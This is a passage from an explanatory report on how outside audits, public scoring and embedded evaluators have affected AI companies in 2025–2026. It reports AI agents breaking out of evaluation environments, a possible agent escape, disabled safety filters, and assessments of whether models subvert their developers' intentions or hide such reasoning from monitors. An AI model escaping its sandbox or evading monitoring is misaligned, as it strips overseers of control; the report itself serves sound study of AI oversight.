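The incidents also show the limits of earlier reviews. METR's staff member had attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring in March, a month before the first break-in that Anthropic failed to notice. That exercise covered some of the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic, but the break-ins happened during evaluations run by an outside company. A reviewer can examine some systems well and still miss a failure elsewhere. Anthropic also has a "responsible AI" certificate from an independent audit, according to The Korea Times, but a general certificate is weak evidence that a particular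 test is sealed off from the internet.

Anthropic's response to METR's October 2025 advice is harder to excuse. METR had told Anthropic to gather and document incidents more thoroughly, so that a claim to have found nothing worrying would be more credible. Anthropic may have improved its records in other ways, but it did not read the transcripts of the April break-in until July, so whatever it did was not enough to catch the kind of event the advice covered. Similarly, Philadelphia Electric failed to act on INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom until the government stepped in.

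### Tracing a change to its cause

Some of these events are much more strongly linked to the changes that followed than others. METR's question about training pressure is the strongest evidence that a review led to a change, because METR describes each step from its question to Anthropic's investigation and the revised text. The companies said they paused training because of the incidents, and Anthropic also cited the incidents when it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in August.

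For most other changes, outsiders know only the order of events, which is weak evidence that a review caused the change. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and OpenAI started its delayed training run two days later. METR's findings may have reassured the company, or OpenAI may have waited to hear them, or it may have finished its new safeguards that week. The order of events is more useful for ruling out causes. OpenAI had announced its two-week pause on 18 August, so METR's published report can't have prompted it, although the investigators might have shared some findings earlier.

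An incident can lead to both a review and a separate change, which makes the review look more effective than it was. Suppose that after a break-in, a company invites an evaluator to stay for a year and also doubles its security staff. If there are fewer break-ins the following year, the evaluator may get credit for what the new staff did. The closer access that Anthropic gave METR in October could likewise get credit for the effects of changes the company was already making after its own incidents. The November study is less open to this objection because McCandlish says Anthropic started the process earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress.

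Conversely, an earlier review may deserve some credit for changes a company makes after an incident. If a security team already has a reviewer's list of 20 weaknesses, it can start repairs as soon as an incident persuades managers to approve the money. Without the review, the repairs would be slower or worse. Nobody has published evidence that a review helped in this way in 2026, and it would be hard for an outsider to detect.

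Private reviews may also have prevented incidents that would otherwise have become widely known. For example, fixing a vulnerability after METR's March exercise might have prevented an agent from escaping in June, and nobody would know that it had.

Developers could make their responses to reviews much easier to trace with little effort. METR's paired reviews already show which objections disappeared after a company revised its text. A developer could do the same for its procedures by publishing a dated reply to each recommendation, stating whether it accepted the recommendation and who was responsible for carrying it out. The reviewer could test six months later whether the developer had made the change. If the details would help attackers, the public version could give only the number of recommendations accepted, rejected and completed. If Anthropic had done this with METR's advice on incidents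 in 2025, outsiders would know whether it had rejected the advice, forgotten it, or followed it and still missed the break-ins.

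## What public scoring and published audits have changed at AI companies

In public scoring, outsiders grade companies on evidence that anyone can read or test, and they publish the results by company name without needing anyone's permission. Readers seldom have to take redacted evidence on trust, as they did with METR's study of Anthropic. If companies act mainly because others are watching, public scoring should have changed their practices more than confidential reviews have.

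### Face analysis before and after a public audit

The clearest early test involved software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. An audit called Gender Shades measured the error rates of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and published the results under the companies' names. The products did worst on women with darker skin. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

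All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon's product misjudged 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.50%.

The first audit didn't test Amazon's or Kairos's products, so the comparison can't show whether they had been improving too. Amazon later updated its product after its own public audit, as Microsoft had done, which is slight evidence that the audits prompted the changes. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested both companies' products with a different set of photographs. Of the tasks it examined, the gaps between groups were smallest in gender classification, the one that auditors had publicly tested. The companies had evidently done more than fit their products to one set of photographs, but they may have improved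 them only on that task.

The products improved, but this problem was unusually easy to fix. The audit produced a few clear numbers, anyone with access to the product could repeat the test, and a more accurate product is easier to sell. By contrast, a developer that delays a release because a safeguard is weak loses money, and outsiders have no agreed test to show that the delay made anyone safer.

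### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford research centre launched in October 2023, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. (A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses.) The indicators cover, for example, the energy a company used in training and the steps it takes to prevent theft of its model. A company gets a point for publishing the information, however good or bad its practice is. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives encouraging developers to share more information as one of its aims.

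Companies disclosed more at first. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to write reports answering each indicator, and every company scored in both years published something new. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index helped cause this increase, which is credible because companies released much of the information in the reports they wrote for it. Some companies also set up internal processes for preparing such disclosures, but this is a change in how they report on their work, not in how they do it.

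In 2025 the average fell to about 41, but much of the scoring had changed, so the drop does not by itself show that companies became less open. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and several of the others became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Only seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14. The researchers compiled reports on another six from public sources, and those six scored about half as much on average as the seven.

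Some companies did become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives several examples:

- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs stopped revealing the size of its training data and how much energy it used.
- Meta still gave the type of chip it trained on but no longer the number, and it published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

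Rankings show a similar pattern and depend less on how hard the indicators were. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. Both published less as AI became a bigger business, despite two years of public scoring.

Customers may influence developers more than the index does. The three highest scorers in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the model was made. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one.

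Scores can also rise without any change in practice. After the researchers sent companies their provisional scores for 2025, companies corrected or expanded their answers through emails and meetings, which raised the average score by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House from 2023 were promises about conduct, so they might be a better test of practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

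Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had published about themselves by the end of 2024. A company therefore got no credit for keeping a promise if it hadn't disclosed doing so, and it could score highly for poor work that it described well. They scored the companies only once, so their results can't show whether any company improved after making the commitments.

The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and disagreed in about a quarter of cases. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average score for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because many of the companies don't make models that generate either.

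Even so, the exercise exposed some unsupported claims. Salesforce said it met one commitment through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because Salesforce did not say that the programme covered its AI systems, an omission they could spot without access to the company.

The companies scored especially badly on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most of the 16 companies had published nothing about weight security that earned a point. The 2025 transparency index later found that eight of its 13 companies described their security measures, and its researchers say some did so because of the index.

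This is good evidence that public scoring can get companies to describe their security, but weak evidence that their security improved, because a company may have had the same protections for years before it wrote about them. The two studies also covered different groups of companies. Someone has to try to break the protections to learn whether they work, as METR did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems.

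### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade safety practice itself in its *AI Safety Index*. For the fourth edition (2026), its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

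The table compares that edition's overall grades with those from the previous winter and from July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven companies.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D | D- |
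| xAI | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |

The numerical scores behind the grades rose from the first summer to the second for every company except xAI, which suggests slow improvement. But from the winter to the second summer, four of these seven companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, which suggests decline. DeepSeek's safety practice may have improved and then deteriorated within a year, but the grading could also have shifted, since the latest edition had one new expert and two new indicators, including one on military use. Changes of a third of a grade are too small to show whether publicity is working.

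The grades also depend on how much a company tells the institute, which sends each one a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey and took the top five places, ahead of the four companies that did not answer. Answering is one of the 37 indicators and gives the experts more evidence to consider, so not answering probably lowers a grade. But companies with little to report may also be less willing to answer. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

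Bad publicity did not have a consistent effect. After the winter edition, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline as having some of the worst grades. By the following summer, Meta's grade had risen slightly and the other two were failing. xAI had also stopped answering the survey, after doing so for every earlier edition.

Public grades did not keep the leading companies to their promises either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the experts had found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic still came first, with the same C+ as before. An overall grade can hide such a retreat because it averages the broken promise with everything else the company does.

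Several companies had meanwhile published fuller safety frameworks, but the institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Companies probably worry more about a law than about a scorecard when they face both.

### Compulsory publication in New York

New York City tried requiring audits and public disclosure by law. Its Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such software only if it has undergone a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

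Employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers them, which leaves a large gap. Wright and colleagues studied 391 employers in 2024 and called the problem "null compliance". If an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it doesn't use this kind of software, has decided that its software falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites this research as evidence that the law has had limited effect.

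The law can also discourage testing, as Matthews and Postlewaite's model predicts. An employer that suspects its software is biased has the most to gain from reading the law narrowly. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses hiring software and explain any exemption it claims, because a false statement would be easier to punish than silence.

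Published audits can also hide bias, because the city's guidance lets an auditor combine data from many employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The software selects 60 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. For each job, one group is half as likely to be selected as the other. The combined figures show 90 men and 90 women selected, so the audit finds no bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that the guidance does not distinguish between overall results and results for each position.

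The rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A lenient auditor can therefore easily produce a reassuring result, and the employer can publish it without saying anything false.

### How companies adapt to being scored

Companies learn what scorers reward. When the transparency index included sample answers in 2025, IBM copied their format in almost all of its answers and got 95 points, the highest score in the index's history. This may be harmless, since answers in a standard format are easier to compare and IBM revealed facts that no other company did. But if a safety scorecard included sample answers, a developer could use them to write a convincing description of a release procedure that its managers often ignore.

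Other companies disclose less. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, including that details of its training could help competitors or people who wanted to attack its models. These reasons may be sound, but they leave the public knowing more about what models can do than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, while four reported on risks at release. Good capability results attract customers, but bad risk results can lead to lawsuits.

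A company can also decline to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted submitted reports. In 2025, only seven of 23 did. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025 and received no score. Anthropic didn't write a report in 2025 either, but the researchers scored it anyway because of its importance. Unless scorers consistently score companies that don't submit reports, a company that expects a bad result will do better by not taking part.

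It is harder to know whether scoring discourages companies from looking for problems. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the questions they used to test their models. A model that has already seen the questions can look more capable than it is. Some companies may have measured the overlap without publishing the result, while others may have avoided measuring it, and both would score zero.

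### What each kind of scrutiny can reach

Public scorers can assess companies that would never invite an auditor. The Future of Life Institute could give DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades without their help, and Buolamwini and Raji could test Amazon's product without asking the company. Scorers can also compare competitors openly, which METR avoided in its report on four companies. Because scorers keep old answers, they can show when a company withdraws information or weakens a promise.

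Public scorers can also pass on their findings to people with more power. According to its researchers, the first transparency index influenced the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a similar ranking of technology and telecommunications companies, which found that it gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. This fits the leverage view, except that the scorer helps create the outside pressure. The effect may take years and won't appear in the next round of scores.

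Public scorers can't find what a company hasn't published or doesn't know. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index on 3 June 2026. Anthropic's first break-in and its disabled bioweapon filters both predate that cutoff, but neither was public when the institute ranked the company first in July. Confidential reviewers don't seem to have found these failures either, but they could have asked to see the test transcripts and check the filter settings.

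Private reviewers can also question a company's account before it becomes final. After METR asked questions, Anthropic found a mistake about its own training that no public document would have revealed. Managers may also accept private criticism more readily than public criticism, as they did at the Wisconsin hospitals, though those hospitals did less in response to it.

The two methods can support each other. In its latest survey, the institute asks companies which outsiders evaluated their models, and whether those evaluators have financial ties to the company, help govern it or depend on it commercially. Without seeing any confidential findings, a scorer can use the answers to reward companies for choosing independent evaluators. That would give developers a reason to arrange better private audits, provided they answer truthfully.

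## What auditors and staff report, and how current AI audits are arranged

Public scores and published reviews seldom record what auditors wanted to examine but couldn't. Auditors and company staff can describe some of this, but their accounts may be biased, since auditors want more work and better access and companies want to look cooperative. The accounts are more useful for finding where audits become less effective than for estimating how often it happens.

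### Surveys and interviews with auditors

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit AI systems or do closely related work. They received 152 answers to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found AI audits so poorly defined that outsiders could hardly check a company's claim to have had one. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings for other experts to review, and a way to evaluate auditors. Auditors would gain business if the law required audits, so their views on such a requirement deserve some caution. Their complaints about missing standards are easier to believe, because clear standards would also expose bad auditors.

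*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reports interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software. It concludes that the law requiring the audits had not effectively established an auditing regime. The law did not clearly define an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers worked out the meaning among themselves. The interviewees disagreed so widely about who was a legitimate auditor that the researchers distinguished four roles. Auditors also struggled to get data. The interviews show that a law can require an audit without giving the auditor much power, though 16 are too few to show how common each problem was.

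People who assess the most advanced models describe a different pressure, which comes from wanting to be invited back. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, but Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Neither described an evaluator leaving out a finding. The pressure may affect wording and choice of topic more than conclusions, and outsiders would find that hard to notice.

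### A year inside AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) provides the closest look at what an AI audit does inside one company. Mökander and Floridi observed AstraZeneca, a large drug company, for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of whether its use of AI matched its ethical principles.

Earlier research on such audits mostly covered what to measure and how to display the results. At AstraZeneca, the main difficulties were ordinary problems of running a large organisation. The company had to decide what the audit should cover, persuade staff to change how they worked, and get departments that worked independently to apply the same standards. It also struggled to measure whether any of this improved outcomes.

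Some of these tasks, such as agreeing on a common standard, have to be done before an auditor can do much. The case therefore fits Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that the prospect of a review can prompt improvements beforehand. It also suggests that an audit report is only a small part of what changes a company. If a developer's research, product and security teams each define a serious incident differently, an auditor can point this out in a paragraph, but someone inside the company has to spend months getting the teams to agree on one definition.

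The study doesn't show that AstraZeneca's AI became safer, since the company found outcomes hard to measure. AstraZeneca also volunteered, and drug companies are used to inspection. A young AI developer may have fewer scattered departments but less practice in following written procedures, and its products change much faster.

### Who pays, and who can say no

The Accenture evaluators embedded at Anthropic work for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and Anthropic pays for their work directly. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work and said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Direct payment creates the same incentive that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat before a central fund took over paying the auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight,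 evaluators who depend on developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has an interest in the solution because it has promoted laws that would license evaluators, but the risk Freedman describes is real in other industries.

METR avoids the problem by taking no fee, even for investigating the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. With this funding, losing a developer's goodwill would hurt METR less than it would hurt a firm that depends on contracts.

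Yet one of METR's own employees described the soft pressure. METR needs access to unreleased models, which only the developers can grant. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked in the nuclear industry, told NPR that people with the right expertise will usually have crossed paths.

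A common fund would solve only part of the problem if developers could still turn away evaluators they disliked. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

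This comes much closer to the whole Gujarat reform than pooled payment alone does. It still relies on companies to keep contributing, and a company could leave after three harsh reports in a row. The experts who advised California's governor in November suggested a firmer arrangement, in which the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. A developer could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor could lose its licence for being too close to the companies it examined.

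The same advice includes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, which would matter little if the law required them, but it would be odd to impose it on companies still deciding whether to have an audit.

### Access, time and people

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first of their four assurance levels as a baseline for leading AI developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information than at the first, rely less on what the company says and assess risk across the whole company. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) writes that the fourth level would be "treaty grade", strong enough to support international agreements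 on AI safety.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them much more access than outside testers have usually had. Depending on the task, this included saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

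Critics compared the programme with a broader promise made in September by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

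The omission of Slack matters because assessors would learn from its messages what to ask about. Formal documents record that a safeguard exists, but an assessor who reads "can we turn this off until Thursday?" knows to check whether anyone turned it back on. Without such messages, assessors depend more on the company to tell them where the problems are, a dependence the second assurance level is meant to reduce. OpenAI's programme seems to go beyond the first level in technical material but fall short of the second.

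Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before its release. It got four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A finding of no serious danger is much weaker evidence after four days of testing than after four weeks, but readers who see only the result can't tell how long the testing took.

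The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a similar limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so even if four companies gave it every document, its staff would not necessarily read them all.

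### What a favourable audit covers

What a company can claim after an audit depends heavily on the audit's scope. In 2021, the consultancy ORCAA published an audit of HireVue, which sells software that scores job interviews. The audit covered one use of the software, in ready-made tests for early-career applicants. HireVue announced that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias, which a customer could easily take to apply to everything the company sold.

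*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021), published the same year, describes an audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with computer games. Researchers at Northeastern University had access to source code and checked whether the company kept its promise to meet the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The software passed. The audit didn't test whether the games identified people who would be good at the job, so a tool that picked applicants at random could in principle have passed too. Employees of pymetrics co-wrote the paper.

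In both audits, the auditors seem to have answered the questions they asked. The problem comes when people summarize a narrow answer as "independently audited". The same could happen with OpenAI's first assessments, which focus on whether models follow human intentions during training and internal use, and whether safeguards would catch them if they didn't.

Apollo's part is the most clearly defined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will examine:

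- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, the reasoning would be detectable.

An assessor could find any of these claims false, which makes them far more useful than a general statement that models are well controlled. But they leave a lot out. A favourable report from Apollo wouldn't show that OpenAI protects its models from theft, or that managers delay a release when a test goes badly. Apollo says it will list the questions it couldn't assess, which should make the report harder to misuse.

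METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training.

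Goodfire, by contrast, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Its work may well make models safer, possibly more than an audit would, but OpenAI's customers shouldn't count it as a fourth independent opinion.

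Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and colleagues wrote guidelines calling for auditors to examine incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. For example, auditors might ask whether a manager's bonus depends on a launch date. None of the four descriptions of OpenAI's assessments includes such a question.

### What assessors may publish

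Apollo will publish two reports on its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms resemble those of METR's November study of Anthropic and have the same drawback for readers.

Under a more unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions.

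OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, because an employee can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to correct. But the rule gives the least protection when the company has no record of the problem, which is when conversation is most needed. Anthropic, for example, had no record when its bioweapon filters were disabled, because the logs were off too.

Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can ask to add people to the approved list. An engineer with an ordinary technical concern may not mind this, but one who thinks a manager has hidden something would have to let the company know he was talking to the assessors. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, but a list approved by the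 company is likely to reflect the company's own blind spots.

Even private access to staff doesn't guarantee that many will talk, as METR found at Anthropic in 2025.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had reason to be careful after the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records.

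Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody told him which conversation was the problem or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

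OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach of trust beyond what the three described in an open letter. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

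Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. Both accounts could be partly right, because someone whose job is to talk to outside investigators can break a confidentiality rule while doing it, especially if the rule is vague. The three had also publicly criticised the company or its industry, which gives their suspicion some basis but doesn't prove it.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. CNBC reports that Balesni told his followers his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible because employees had watched the main contact with METR lose his job for reasons the company wouldn't explain in public, and they could not know which conversations were safe.

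This is a problem for the candour view, because confidentiality doesn't protect staff from their own employer. Clear written rules on what staff may tell assessors would help. OpenAI might reasonably see its approved list as such a rule, since anyone on it knows they may talk, but the list doesn't help other staff. California's advisers recommended extending the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

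### Who checks the repair

An auditor who finds a flaw usually has to leave the repair to the company. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which was that companies should have time to fix flaws before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly give companies this time too, so that their reports don't alert attackers to unfixed flaws.

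Delaying publication gives the company a deadline to fix the flaw, which can be useful pressure. But if the assessor then publishes without repeating the test, readers learn only that the company says it has fixed the flaw. A flaw can also return when engineers change the model, so a filter that passes in March may fail in June.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every conclusion, and want a conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. An automated check that sent one forbidden question a day through each contractor's account could have revealed the disabled filters at Anthropic within a day. Brundage and colleagues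 also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The White House accord makes independent directors responsible for repairs, but most of them will need someone else to tell them whether a repair works. That advice will be of little use if it comes from someone who reports to a manager who resisted the repair. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that California's advisers would send auditors' unredacted findings to state regulators and have assessments continue over time. A regulator could then notice if the same finding appeared two years in a row.

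### Whether the law should require audits

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that organisations that do assessments only to meet a legal requirement tend to do the minimum. He told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors may then lack the company's "buy-in" for anything more than superficial changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing, which a company may do to reassure the public without sincerely looking for problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

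O'Shaughnessy and Bauer-Kahan can each point to evidence from other fields. As O'Shaughnessy would expect, audits under New York's hiring law were narrow, and many employers published nothing. Carmakers also learned more from voluntary recalls than from mandatory ones. Bauer-Kahan could cite Responsible Care, a chemical industry program whose members assessed themselves for years and improved no faster than nonmembers.

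The disagreement depends largely on what the law would require. If it requires a certificate, companies will look for the cheapest one. But if it lets an outside auditor choose what to examine, a company can't easily work out the minimum in advance, because it doesn't know which safeguard the auditor will test. Law is also the obvious way to give auditors enough time, since a statute could require the 20 days that SecureBio could not insist on.

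A law can't compel buy-in, since engineers who are required to answer an auditor's questions can still keep quiet about anything they aren't asked. At AstraZeneca, much of the work consisted of persuading people, and a company that resents its auditor may not make that effort. A sensible law might therefore guarantee access, time and the choice of auditor, while leaving companies free to invite further reviews. The main uncertainty is how staff would treat an auditor they had not chosen.

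Developers prefer flexibility in how outside assessments are used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that these assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them. It says that internal teams know their systems best, but that outsiders can confirm a company's results, test its claims by other methods or supply expertise it lacks. The forum favours choosing the timing and depth of assessments according to the model and the risk, so that they are most likely to produce useful results.

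The forum gives good practical reasons for repeating only some tests. Repeating a whole set takes a great deal of time and computing power, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. Outsiders who repeat only the tests with results closest to a danger threshold may learn nearly as much in far less time and with far less computing power. The forum also acknowledges that repeating tests often reveals mistakes in the originals, which is an argument for doing it more.

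Under this approach, however, the developer decides when an outside assessment is appropriate and how deep it should go. Bauer-Kahan objects to that discretion. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes auditing, told Kahn that companies "kind of write their own rules."

The largest developers have nevertheless supported some legislation. According to CNBC, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed two bills that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed in September. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. It also told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, that it supported the bill's plan for the government to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A developer may support such a law because it believes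 in auditing, because one federal rule is easier to follow than many state ones, or because competitors would have to bear the same cost.

### Arrangements at the end of November 2026

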